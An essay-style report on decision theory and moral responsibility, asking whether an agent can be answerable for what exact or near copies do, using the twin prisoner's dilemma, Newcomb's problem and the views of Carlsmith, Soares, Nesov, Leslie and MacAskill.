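# Acausal influence and responsibility: can you answer for outcomes in worlds you only model?

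## The question and the terms it needs

A much-debated case in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, concerns two people who are exact copies of each other. Police hold them in separate rooms and invite each to confess. Neither cares what happens to the other. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls them Twinky and her clone and gives them the prison sentences below.

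| | Clone confesses | Clone stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky confesses | 5 years each | Twinky 0, clone 10 |
| Twinky stays silent | Twinky 10, clone 0 | 1 year each |

Confessing is the dominant act for Twinky, meaning that it shortens her sentence whatever her clone does. It cuts the sentence from ten years to five if the clone confesses, and from one year to none if the clone keeps quiet. Schwarz accepts the consequence that two rational copies will serve five years each, where two irrational ones would have served one. But because the prisoners are copies, they weigh the same considerations and reach the same answer, and they know this about themselves. If Twinky confesses, her clone does too, so the two outcomes in which they act differently are practically impossible.

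The disputed question is whether anyone can blame Twinky for the clone's own act of confessing, in a room she cannot reach. Her confession has an ordinary effect on the clone's sentence, lengthening it by five years if the clone also confesses and by nine if the clone stays silent. That effect comes about through the court, so nobody needs a new theory to hold her responsible for it.

Some theorists think that when she decides, she also settles what happens in that room. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Can you control the past?*, uses twins of this sort to argue that you can control events you have no causal contact with. Others think she settles only what happens in her own room. The debate began over which choice is rational, and most of its vocabulary comes from that question.

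### Instances, algorithms and policies

An *instance* of a piece of reasoning is one running of it, at one place and time. Twinky at her table is one instance, and her clone is another. They share a *decision algorithm*, the part of an agent's reasoning that turns a described choice into an answer. Other agents or models may run the same algorithm, and two people could share one and have little else in common.

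A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation one might meet, including situations that never arise. "Stay silent if the other prisoner is my clone, confess if she is a stranger" is a policy, and Twinky can hold it even if no stranger ever turns up. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov points out that an agent's policy determines how its instances act and, in general, which instances exist. For example, if the police only question people they expect to talk, a firm policy of silence means that the interrogation never happens.

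Your choice has *acausal influence* on a distant or modelled outcome when the outcome depends on your choice, but not through any of the choice's physical effects. The label is slightly loaded, since a sceptic can grant that Twinky's answer and the clone's answer always match and still deny that either prisoner influences the other. The match still needs an explanation, and the best-known proposal is *subjunctive dependence*, from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). Two systems are subjunctively dependent when their behaviour matches because both compute the same function.

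Their example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into each, both will show 7336, even if they differ in design and no signal passes between them. If one of them might be faulty, each display is weaker evidence of what the other shows, but it is still evidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, no shared computation lies behind the match, and the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one. The relation also includes ordinary causation as a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down the Paris display would have written something else had the display been different.

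Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a function is. That is reasonable in a paper about choosing well, but the question is harder to leave open once we ask who, or what, is answerable for the function's output.

### Three rules for choosing

Under all three theories, an agent weights the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. The theories differ in how they assign those probabilities. To evaluate an option, the agent has to imagine taking it, and the theories differ in what they hold fixed in that imagined case.

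*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had done. Write V for the value of the outcome, E for its expected value, x for what you have observed and a for a possible act, and read the upright bar as "given". EDT then picks the a with the highest

E(V | Act = a, Obs = x).

To suppose an act in this way, you add it to your beliefs as if you had just learned of it, then revise everything except your observations as the evidence requires. If Twinky supposes that she confesses, she should become nearly certain that her clone confesses.

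*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose effects are best in expectation:

E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator sets the act directly, recomputes whatever is causally downstream of it, and leaves everything else unchanged. An older formula by David Lewis makes it easier to see what stays fixed. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an act A has the expected utility Σ P(K) × U(K & A), where each K is a full hypothesis about how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. The weight P(K) does not depend on A. Twinky may think it likely or unlikely that her clone confesses, but she must use the same probability when evaluating confession and silence.

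*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the rule to choose the output of your decision algorithm that is best given everything that depends on that output. Yudkowsky and Soares write it with Pearl's operator too, and move the point at which the hand goes in:

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

P stands for the agent's beliefs and G for a map of what depends on what, both logically and causally. The expression in the inner brackets is the answer the algorithm gives on those inputs. If that answer is set to "confess", both prisoners confess, because both are running the algorithm. Everything that does not depend on the answer stays the same. The observations x no longer serve as evidence and only mark which answer is in question. This allows updateless choice, which means following the policy that looked best before certain facts were known. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal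 Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) summarises FDT well: "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave."

EDT and CDT differ in which of two ordinary kinds of supposition they use. Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, illustrates both with the supposition that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If you simply add this to what you know, as in EDT, you will infer that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped Hitler from using them, because you know he did not. If you instead ask what would have happened had the weapons programme succeeded, as in CDT, you will think he would probably have used them.

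In the twins' case, CDT uses the chance q that the clone confesses, whatever Twinky does. Her expected sentence is 5q years if she confesses and 1 + 9q if she stays silent, so confessing always shortens it by between one and five years. EDT instead uses the chance p that the clone makes the same choice as she does. Her expected sentence is then 5p years if she confesses and 10 − 9p if she stays silent, so silence is better once p exceeds five sevenths, or about 71%. For exact copies, p is practically 1, so she compares five years for confessing with one for silence. FDT gives the same comparison because under it Twinky considers only the cases in which both confess or both stay silent.

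Much therefore depends on whether we can coherently imagine "what my algorithm outputs" being different. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software agents that have identical source code. We can imagine changing the result of compiling the code on one machine, which changes only that machine's decision, or we can imagine the code compiling differently in every case, which changes the twin's decision too. We can draw either change on a graph, but only the second matches how FDT treats the twins. The second is also odd, because a function that in fact returns "stay silent" on a given input could not have returned anything else.

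Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this and say that working out such dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. Schwarz is unpersuaded. When mathematicians suppose something false for a proof, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that reasoning, every outcome would follow from supposing that the algorithm had answered otherwise. He knows of no good model for supposing the impossible. His objection shows that "her clone would have kept quiet if she had" does not yet have agreed truth conditions, which matters to anyone who wants to base blame on it, though it does not show that the twins' answers fail to match.

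### Newcomb's problem

Most of the argument between the theories has been about another puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected you to take both. Nothing you do now will change what is in the boxes.

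Under EDT the sums are these:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So you take one box. The predictor could be much less accurate than this, because *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) shows that EDT favours one box at any accuracy above 50.05%. Under CDT the accuracy is irrelevant, because the chance p that the million is already there is held fixed. One box is worth p × $1,000,000 and two boxes are worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever p is. An FDT agent gets the same figures as EDT, $990,000 against $11,000, because the predictor has an accurate model of her decision algorithm. Fifty-seven years of debate, by Neal's count, have produced no consensus.

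EDT and FDT agree about the boxes and the prisoners, but on a simple reading of EDT they differ in the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, smoking does no harm, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. Smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion, so under the simple reading of EDT you don't smoke. Defenders of EDT reply that you would already have noticed the craving, so smoking would give you no further evidence. Under CDT and FDT, you smoke. The lesion does not compute anything about you and resembles the pink calculators. This case matters for responsibility because hardly anyone would blame a smoker for having the lesion. If you can be answerable for things you don't cause, they should not include everything that correlates with what you do.

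Neal describes predictors for Newcomb's problem that could exist today. They sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and look up what most people in each category have done. Such a predictor could be right more than 50.05% of the time without modeling anyone's reasoning, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's own distinction it seems closer to the lesion than to a twin. "Newcomb's problem" would then cover at least two situations, only one of which includes a copy of you.

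The way you think might affect the prediction, even though your act cannot. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, treats the agent's decision theory as a separate variable with an arrow to the prediction, because a predictor may pick up signs of how you reason from your eye movements, body language or neural activity. He then asks which theory a policy-maker should instil in a whole population. With the usual stakes and some simplifying assumptions, CDT does better than EDT only if switching from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-box prediction by less than one in a thousand. His calculation is about money, but the causal link from reasoning to prediction is also relevant to blame. Someone who thinks we answer only for what we cause can still ask whether you helped make yourself the kind of reasoner the predictor saw.

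### Three claims in one word

People who ask whether Twinky is "responsible" for her clone's confession may mean any of three things: whether the confession depends on her choice, so that the clone would have chosen differently if she had; whether she should count the confession when she makes her decision; or whether she is open to blame for it, as she would be open to credit if the clone stayed silent. In this report, "dependence" refers to the first, "having reason to count" to the second, and "answerable" only to the third.

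An outcome can depend on what someone does, or matter to their decision, without their being responsible for it. If a driver's well-kept brakes fail without warning and he hits a wall, the damage depends on his having set out that morning, but nobody blames him. A farmer considers the chance of frost when he decides when to plant, though the frost does not depend on him and no one will hold him responsible for it. Blame has its own conditions, including control and knowledge, and a theory of rational choice does not supply them.

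Twinky's case separates them in a less obvious way. By stipulation, she does not care about her clone. If she follows FDT and stays silent, it is because she would rather serve one year than five. She considers the clone's confession only because it would lengthen her own sentence, and she gives no weight to the clone's years in prison. So FDT could be correct about what she should do and still leave open whether she would have wronged anyone by confessing.

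Conversely, a decision theory does not by itself settle who is to blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperation between psychological twins is "auspicious but not efficacious": one player's cooperation is a good sign that the other will cooperate, but does not help cause it. This concerns what a player should count when she chooses. She might accept it, confess with a clear head, and still wonder afterwards whether two people who were bound to act alike can each disown what the other did. Concluding from CDT that she is not to blame requires a premise that CDT does not contain, namely that blame follows causal effects. Concluding from FDT that she is to blame requires a different premise about blame, which is not part of FDT either.

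### The worlds at issue

A clone in the next room is at least a person whom someone could go and visit. The argument extends to places that are much harder to visit. A *modelled world* is one that an agent represents in thought, prediction or simulation without observing it or acting on it physically, and the cases in the literature fall into five kinds:

- A distant region is a part of the real universe too far away for any signal to reach, where someone may be running your decision algorithm.
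- A predictor's model is whatever she consults in order to forecast you, which might be a mental picture or some notes on scratch paper.
- A simulation is a computer process that works through your reasoning, perhaps in enough detail to count as another instance of it.
- A branch that did not happen is a way things could have gone from some earlier point, such as the case in which a coin that landed heads had landed tails.
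- A world merely imagined exists only as a thought, like the scene you construct while wondering what would follow if you took both boxes.

These kinds of world differ in how far they exist independently of anyone's thoughts. A distant region exists whether or not anyone thinks about it, and people in it can suffer. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the scenarios an agent builds while deliberating are tools made from her beliefs, possibly very sparse ones, and that their theory does not require these scenarios to be possible worlds existing apart from her mind. Twinky, for example, does not harm a clone by picturing one in prison.

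The distinction between a predictor's model and a simulation is the least secure. Neal argues that a predictor could come close to perfect accuracy only by simulating the chooser's thoughts, and that the simulation would itself be conscious if functionalism is true. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. A chooser facing the boxes could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, and Neal concludes that even a causal decision theorist should take one box.

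## The view that you control what your copies do

Neal's chooser can take one box and remain a causal decision theorist, because she may be the simulation whose choice fills the box. Carlsmith wants a case where that reasoning isn't available. In his case, you are a deterministic computer program, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. You want money for yourself and don't care what your copies get. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, put it light-years away, and show both of you the same simulated room, with a whiteboard and markers. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand.

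### The whiteboards

Suppose that before you decide about the money, you write something on your whiteboard. The same words appear on your copy's whiteboard, because he is running the same program on the same inputs. Carlsmith imagines a prize of ten million dollars for making the boards differ. You will never win it, because any trick that occurs to you also occurs to him. Tossing a coin won't help, since the simulated coin in his room lands the same way as yours. Unless something malfunctions, the boards match as a matter of logic. No signal between the rooms produces the match, and he would finish writing before light from your room could reach his.

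If you send the million, your copy does too, and you get a million. If you keep the thousand, he does too, and you get only a thousand. You could get $1,001,000, or nothing, only if the same program gave two different answers to the same input. Someone who thinks "even if he sends his million, I do better by keeping my thousand" is reasoning about a case that cannot happen.

Carlsmith also argues from expected payoffs. Suppose you start out 99% sure that your copy will keep his thousand. Under CDT, you use that figure for both of your options, so sending is worth $10,000 and keeping is worth $11,000. But anyone who understands the set-up expects a million from sending, not $10,000. Whatever probability you start from, under CDT you choose by numbers you know to be wrong. This is the strongest part of his case, because it doesn't depend on finding the whiteboards eerie. A causal theorist can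 reply that the $10,000 measures what sending would bring about with the copy's choice held fixed, and isn't a forecast, but she then has to explain why someone who wants money should go by that measure.

Two-boxers who end up poorer in Newcomb's problem can make the standard excuse that the predictor chose to reward irrational people. The twin case also rules out this excuse, because no one in it is rewarding irrationality. Carlsmith doesn't need to say that you should have committed yourself in advance either, since his argument is just as good after the copying as before it.

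### What "control" means here

Carlsmith means that it is up to you what you write and that your copy will write the same, so you can pick the words on the copy's distant board, though he does not think you cause them.

This view relies on compatibilism, which holds that a choice can be free even though earlier events determined it. Suppose the authorities copied you on Monday and you choose on Friday. Monday's program and Friday's inputs together determine your choice. Carlsmith reverses the familiar argument that you are not free because you would have to be free to choose the past. He argues that you are free to choose, only one choice fits the past, and so in some sense you choose what the past was. To check this, he suggests taking a Monday copy that nobody has touched since and running it on the same inputs after you have chosen. It will do what you did. You haven't changed anything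 about Monday, because it was always true that the copy would make that choice, but on Friday you decided which choice it was.

The idea that you control what your copies do sounds less odd if you consider that in a deterministic world nobody changes the future either, in the sense of making it first one thing and then another. We still say that people control what they eat for lunch. The causal theorist will reply that choosing a sandwich causes you to eat it, whereas a choice on Friday causes nothing on the Monday before. Carlsmith reasonably asks why that difference should matter so much if both outcomes were fixed all along, but he doesn't show that the causal theorist has no answer.

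The control also runs in both directions. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), the philosopher John Leslie imagines a deterministic universe whose two halves mirror each other, so that his double throws a stone whenever he does. Leslie does not throw the double's stone, but he can ensure that the double throws it. He calls this "quasi-causation" and points out that, unlike causation, it is reciprocal, since the double also quasi-causes Leslie's throw. Carlsmith likewise calls each twin the other's puppet, but then decides that neither is a puppet and both are free.

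Carlsmith leaves much unsettled, including who or what has the control. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the essay, prefers to think of the agent as the algorithm that both twins run, rather than think of one twin as controlling the other. Carlsmith rejects CDT without adopting a replacement, though he leans weakly towards EDT. He also doubts that anyone can yet say from which standpoint an agent should judge her policies. When readers objected to the word "control", he answered that he wasn't especially attached to it and cared more about the decision theory, but the word matters more when the question is about blame.

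### Not knowing which twin you are

A causal theorist might get the same results if she is unsure who she is. Carlsmith calculates an example for Newcomb's problem. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real chooser or the predictor's simulation, you are 99% confident that both versions take one box, and you care only about what the real one gets. Under CDT, taking one box is then worth $995,005 and taking two is worth $495,505, because if you are the simulation, choosing one box causes the million to be there.

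The result depends on the simulation caring about money that goes to someone else. If it wants money only for itself, it gets nothing whatever it does, so only the half of the calculation in which you are real still counts. If you are 99% confident that both versions take two boxes, the expected value is $5,000 for taking one box and $5,500 for taking both. Carlsmith's twins are also selfish. Whichever twin you are, keeping the thousand dollars causes you to have $1,000 more, so your uncertainty about which one you are doesn't change what CDT recommends.

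He also varies the case so that you know which one you are. You have a blue hat and your copy has a red one, or the authorities have altered the copy's values so that he wants paperclips and you want a flourishing utopia. If your choices are still correlated closely enough, and you both gain enough from cooperating, he thinks you should cooperate. A predictor might also work from your genes or from watching people like you, in which case there is no simulation that you could be. Neal's argument still works for choosers who care about their originals and face a predictor who simulates them, but it doesn't work for the twins.

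### When the match is imperfect

Real people are not software twins. A slightly faulty copying process, or a little randomness in the room, would be enough to make the whiteboards differ. Twinky and her clone might still press the same button most of the time. On an evidential calculation, Twinky does better by staying silent if p, the chance that her clone does as she does, is above 5/7. At 90%, she expects 1.9 years if she stays silent and 4.5 if she confesses. At 60%, she expects 4.6 years if she stays silent and 3 if she confesses, so she should confess.

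The clone may be more likely to match one of Twinky's choices than the other, which a single p can't represent. If c is the chance that the clone confesses given that Twinky confesses, and s is the chance that it stays silent given that she stays silent, silence is better for her when 5c + 9s is more than 10. Raising s therefore favours silence more than raising c by the same amount. If the clone is certain to confess whenever she does, s only has to exceed 5/9, or about 56%.

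With other stakes, the required reliability can be much lower. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) uses the payoffs that Carlsmith later gave his twins, and finds that cooperating has the higher evidential value once average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. That puts the threshold at 50.05%. The same formula applies to Twinky's case. Confessing saves her five years or one, depending on the clone's choice, for an average of three. The clone's silence saves her five years or nine, depending on her own choice, for an average of seven. So r is 3/7 and the threshold is 5/7. Even a crude replica could exceed Lewis's threshold, and he remarks that the easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament.

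Leslie adds that it makes no difference why the match sometimes fails. If one computer model of you is wrong 8% of the time because its electricity supply is irregular, and another is wrong just as often because it is a rough likeness, you have the same reason to cooperate with either.

Carlsmith concedes that the feeling of control fades faster than the reason to cooperate. An exact copy will match anything you do, however silly the act or your reason for it. A near copy would soon diverge from you if you started playing around, even if you both still made the same choice when real money was at stake. He thinks the correlation under the real incentives should guide your choice. That seems right for choosing, but it weakens the claim to control, because you can no longer put whatever sentence you like on your copy's board and can only make it more likely, by your own estimate, that your copy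 presses a particular button.

### The objection that you only learn about your copy

Lewis drew the opposite conclusion from his own formula. He thought it rational to confess no matter how alike the partners are or how certain they are of deciding alike, because confessing is still the dominant act. Schwarz calls the advice to stay silent "insane", while admitting that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. On Lewis and Schwarz's view, Twinky's silence would be good news about her clone, but acting to get good news, which Lewis called managing the news, is a mistake.

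Newcomb's problem is a poor example for this objection. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that FDT and some other rivals of EDT also recommend one-boxing. The objection needs a case where even one-boxers find EDT's advice silly. The usual example is the smoking lesion, in which the lesion, not smoking, causes cancer. If it is foolish to abstain from smoking just to get better news about the lesion, it may also be foolish to stay silent just to get better news about the clone.

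Defenders of EDT reply that managing the news is harder than it looks. In Carlsmith's example, you fear that your candidate lost yesterday's election. If you're rational, refusing to read the paper or writing a happier headline on it will leave you just as worried. Defenders use the "tickle" defence to make the same point about the lesion. Suppose the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, and 90% of people with the craving have the lesion, among smokers and non-smokers alike. Once you notice the craving, you already know that your chance of having the lesion is 90% whether or not you smoke, so under EDT you may as well smoke.

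### Where the defence stops working

In another essay, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz says this reply assumes that the lesion works through a desire and that you know your own desires. He doubts the second assumption, because a decision theory requires you to do what is best by your actual desires, and you can do that without being able to say what they are. In his revised case, the faulty gene produces a desire so strong that everyone who has it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that, and you can't tell by introspection how strong your desire is. Abstaining would then be excellent evidence that you are healthy, so under EDT you abstain. Schwarz is not quite sure the case is coherent. Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes a related case with agents that cannot read their own source code, and Carlsmith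 accepts that EDT goes wrong in such cases.

A puzzle from Yudkowsky and Soares is a problem for evidential decision theory (EDT) even if you have perfect self-knowledge. Termites would cost you a million dollars. A reliable predictor finds out whether you have them, and writes to you if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 on getting the letter. If you get the letter and pay, you almost certainly have no termites, so EDT recommends paying. Yet people who always refuse have termites no more often than people who pay; they just get fewer letters. Carlsmith regards this as solidly damning for EDT. The tickle defense, which appeals to self-knowledge, doesn't help because you already know your own mind completely. Your choice can therefore be correlated with an outcome, even given full self-knowledge, without giving you control over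 it.

Anyone who believes in acausal control needs a way to distinguish the twins case from the termites case. Carlsmith's nearest thing to a test is to imagine trying out different choices many times with play money. In Newcomb's problem, you could try every trick you can think of, and the box would be filled or empty to match your choice every time. In the smoking case, if half the population had the lesion and you abstained in a million lives in a row and were born without it each time, it would begin to look as if you did control the lesion, and abstaining would no longer seem foolish. More probably, the correlation would break down once you began to experiment. Carlsmith admits that it may also break down in many versions of Newcomb's problem and the twins case.

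Leslie's neater rule is that you can ensure behaviour that has causes like those of your own behaviour, but never the causes themselves. By smoking, you might ensure that your identical twin smokes, but not that he has the gene that leads to smoking. The rule also narrows Carlsmith's claim about the past. On Friday you could settle what an old copy does when someone runs it, but not what state the copy was in on Monday.

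Another problem with the tickle defence is that it may remove the reason to take only one box in Newcomb's problem. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that whatever links your choice to a prediction must work through your beliefs and desires, which you will know by the time you choose. Huttegger (2023) models this in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. At first you think the million is 90% likely to be there if you take one box and 10% likely if you take both, so one box is worth $900,000 and two are worth $101,000. As you learn about your leanings, the two probabilities get closer, and once they are less than a tenth of a percentage point apart, two boxes are worth more.

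Brian Skyrms had objected that such deliberation can stall, leaving you undecided with the correlation still in place. In Huttegger's models, you go on learning about yourself even when the options look equally good, and you end up taking both boxes. Huttegger allows that this fails if you think hidden factors other than your beliefs, desires and decision rule affect your choice. Where it succeeds, EDT no longer gives the answers that attracted Carlsmith to it.

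Exact copies avoid this problem. As long as Twinky is undecided, she is certain that her clone will do whatever she does, and learning about her own desires can't weaken that certainty unless she can infer from them what she will do. The problem is more serious for imperfect copies, because much of what they share may be beliefs and desires that Twinky already knows about. In that case, she learns little more about the clone from her own act. The p that has to exceed 5/7 is therefore the probability that their acts match, given everything she knows about herself. The rate at which earlier pairs of prisoners matched could be far higher than that.

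### Whose confession it is

If Carlsmith is right about exact copies, the clone's confession is partly Twinky's doing, because it was up to her whether the clone confessed, and she knew it. It is only partly her doing because the clone also decided, just as freely. By the same reasoning, Twinky's confession is partly the clone's doing.

Carlsmith does not draw this conclusion. He writes about how to get what you want and offers no account of blame. He comes closest when he imagines reading about the prison camps of the First World War and hoping that the guards were kind. He wonders whether this gives you some weak reason to be kinder yourself, since you and the guards may reason a little alike, and whether it is crazy to think so. He is asking what to consider when you act, and he doesn't ask whether an unkind reader shares the blame for the guards' cruelty.

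Leslie says that if he and his double each commit one murder, each of them causes one death and ensures two. He finds no very strong reason to treat responsibility for what you ensure as entirely different, morally, from responsibility for what you cause. He also doesn't think that sharing responsibility reduces it. If all the supporters of a party are exactly alike in whatever makes people vote, each of them ensures that either all of them vote or none do. In his view, a supporter can't excuse staying at home by pointing out that the others ensure this too.

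These responsibilities can't be added up in the ordinary way. Two murderers who each ensure two deaths have still killed only two people between them, and Leslie makes a similar point about votes, which would otherwise multiply without limit. His main argument is also weaker than his examples. He looked for a strong reason to separate ensuring from causing and found none, but someone who thinks we answer only for what we cause will say he overlooked one. The double pulled his own trigger for his own reasons, and would have been a murderer whether or not anyone stood on the other side of the mirror.

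## The view that the shared algorithm is in control and the person is not

Leslie and Carlsmith both begin with two agents, each of whom has some influence over the other. Nate Soares, who developed FDT with Yudkowsky, agrees with Carlsmith about what to choose in the twin case and in Newcomb's problem but describes the choices differently. In notes he sent Carlsmith in 2022, he denies that he can personally control the past. In his view, his decision algorithm is in control, and it controls only what comes after each of its instances.

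### The person and the algorithm

Soares thinks the matching whiteboards seem like magic only because Carlsmith takes "you" to mean one body in one room. In his view, if two rooms contain exact copies having the same experiences, no further fact makes only one of them you. You are both, until they see different things and become two people. Your words appear on both boards because you are in both rooms. So Soares is willing to say that you control what happens in both rooms when the copies are exact.

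People may share a decision algorithm with others who aren't exact copies of them. To separate the algorithm from the whole person, Soares gives the predictor in Newcomb's problem, often called Omega, a little sister named Omicron. She can't work out what you would draw on a whiteboard, but she can easily work out whether you would take one box. She only has to reason correctly about the part of you that handles such choices, and Soares counts that reasoning as an instance of your algorithm. So Omicron ran your algorithm before the box was filled, without running the whole person who has your memories and recent experiences.

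This account doesn't require backward causation. The algorithm first gives its answer in Omicron's head, and that answer causes her, in the ordinary way, to fill the box or leave it empty. Later the algorithm gives the same answer in your head, and you take one box or two. The algorithm controls nothing that happened before its first instance.

Soares compares this to arithmetic. Suppose you use a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, find that it doesn't, and place a bet because of the result. Later, Soares uses a different calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, and one step is checking whether 7 divides it. His longer calculation contains the check that decided your bet, but it would be odd to say that his calculation caused you to bet. He thinks of himself as the longer calculation and of his decision algorithm as the step inside it. In his view, the box is full because the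 algorithm takes one box. Omicron looked at a different instance of the algorithm, so it seems "a bit weird to blame it on me".

He is using "blame" loosely here, since a full box is good news and he is only asking what explains it. But the same reasoning applies to bad outcomes. If Twinky and a stranger share only a decision algorithm and both confess, the algorithm explains both confessions, and neither woman explains the other's confession.

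### Whether you control the algorithm

Carlsmith expected to go on finding this magical, because he identifies with his whole self. If a squid-person ten light-years away ran his decision algorithm, he would feel that he was controlling something else. Soares answered with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. He imagined the two of them playing it from opposite sides of a room. Both recognise the game, do the same calculation, reason a little about the other player and reach the same conclusion. Soares says that the calculation controls what both of them do and that neither player controls the other.

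He then changes the task to show how little the players share. Each must draw a picture that would make a child laugh, and they get a bonus if the pictures are identical. Even if both aim for the most obvious picture, their drawings won't match, because too much of what goes into Carlsmith's is peculiar to him.

Carlsmith replied that he could still imagine feeling some control over a good enough predictor, but that he and Soares would soon be arguing about the best way to talk. Soares conceded that you do control a predictor who looks at you and copies your answer. Both men take one box, but Carlsmith's wording makes the distant outcome partly up to you, while Soares's usually doesn't.

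Carlsmith also asked whether Soares controls the output of the algorithm. If he does, he indirectly controls the contents of the box. Soares answered that "the algorithm controls the output of me". He follows logical decision theory (LDT), the family of theories that includes FDT, and he can't make LDT recommend taking two boxes because he can't make that the better-paying choice.

In the notes, Soares separates the person from the algorithm and gives the control to the algorithm. This departs from earlier work, some of it his own. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the forerunner of FDT, represented the decision-maker as a computational process and the decision as its output. In Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, an agent who faces her twin asks how "this very course of reasoning" should conclude, as if she and the reasoning were the same thing. Levinstein and Soares (2020) are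 more explicit in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They argue that you are free to cooperate or defect, so you control your algorithm, and therefore your twin's, because it is the same algorithm.

The earlier argument seems better on this point. Yudkowsky and Soares had distinguished having no say in which decision procedure you follow from having no say in what you do. Soares can't make LDT recommend two boxes, but that shows only that he has no say in what LDT recommends. He adds that nobody can defy their own decision algorithm, because anyone who seems to have done so has misidentified the part of them that makes decisions. But if the algorithm is by definition whatever in him makes the decision, it is hard to see how its deciding differs from his. He partly accepts this, saying that the algorithm is part of him, so some part of him does control the output.

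Soares makes a larger concession about people who are still wavering between CDT and LDT. Their way of deciding is complicated and messy, and it depends on their personality and whatever arguments they have just heard. So much of the person goes into the choice that "they" and "their algorithm" mean nearly the same thing, and he won't quibble if someone says that they determine the answer. He no longer considers himself one of these people.

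One reader of the notes pointed out that Omicron might know what CDT and LDT each recommend without being able to tell which the waverer will settle on, in which case the contents of the box don't depend on how she resolves her doubts. In general, it seems that the more a choice depends on the whole person, the fewer other places are likely to run the same reasoning. A committed follower of LDT may share her algorithm with many others, but Soares denies that she, the whole person, controls what they do. The waverer's algorithm is nearly all her own, so perhaps nobody else runs it.

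It is also not always clear what counts as an instance of the algorithm. Levinstein and Soares discuss a story in which Death says he is coming for you tomorrow and has already chosen which city to wait in by predicting where you will go. They suggest he might make the prediction by looking you up in an appointment book, and they hold that if the book is reliable, its entry depends on your algorithm. But a book doesn't reason, so the entry isn't obviously an instance of any algorithm. Soares's later account would cover this case only if whoever or whatever produced the entry had first worked through your reasoning.

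### Answers that settle who exists

In his comment on Carlsmith's essay, Nesov gives a different reason for treating the algorithm as the agent. He imagines distant rooms, numbered 1 to 5 on the outside, where copies of you write whole numbers on blackboards. A room has someone in it only if its number differs from the number written by at most one. If your algorithm's answer is 3, there are copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4. If the answer is 6, the only copy is in room 5. Nesov says you may carefully write a 7, and then all the rooms are empty.

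Carlsmith's account of twins controlling each other doesn't fit this case, because it assumes a fixed set of twins, and here the answer determines how many there are. Nesov gives two more examples. In one, you might be inside the predictor's box along with the million, so that if you take both boxes, you never existed. In the other, your grandfather might have decided to have children only if his grandchildren would take one box.

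The rooms also make it hard to blame a person. If the answer is 7, every room is empty and no copy ever writes it, so only the algorithm is left to hold responsible for the emptiness.

Nesov sees difficulties with his own proposal. If you are the algorithm, which algorithm are you, and what is running you? An instance can lose control over others by thinking too much, or by setting aside so much of what it knows that it has too many possibilities to work through. An algorithm's decision may even determine which algorithm the same instance runs next. Nesov takes this as a further reason not to identify yourself with an instance, but for blame it seems to be a reason to do so. Someone who has changed how she thinks still has to answer for what she did before, and she is connected to that act by her continuous life rather than by an algorithm she no longer runs.

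### Whether any fact settles which algorithm you run

Soares and Nesov both assume that there is a fact about which algorithm a person or a predictor is running. William MacAskill denies this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He describes an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land, which is identical except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator displays 4 and the foreign one displays −4.

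If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign, so the algorithms differ. If people there use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and the algorithm each one runs depends on how somebody interprets its output. Whether a predictor who simulates you has run your algorithm would also depend on interpretation. Under FDT, you should take one box if she has and both if she hasn't.

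Attempts to say when a physical process carries out a computation usually look for a mapping from physical states to computational ones. MacAskill objects that such mappings are too easy to find. Under one of them, some process in the US economy might happen to match your decision algorithm, so supposing that the algorithm had a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different. If Twinky were responsible for whatever runs her algorithm, she might be responsible for a recession, and choosing a different mapping could remove that responsibility.

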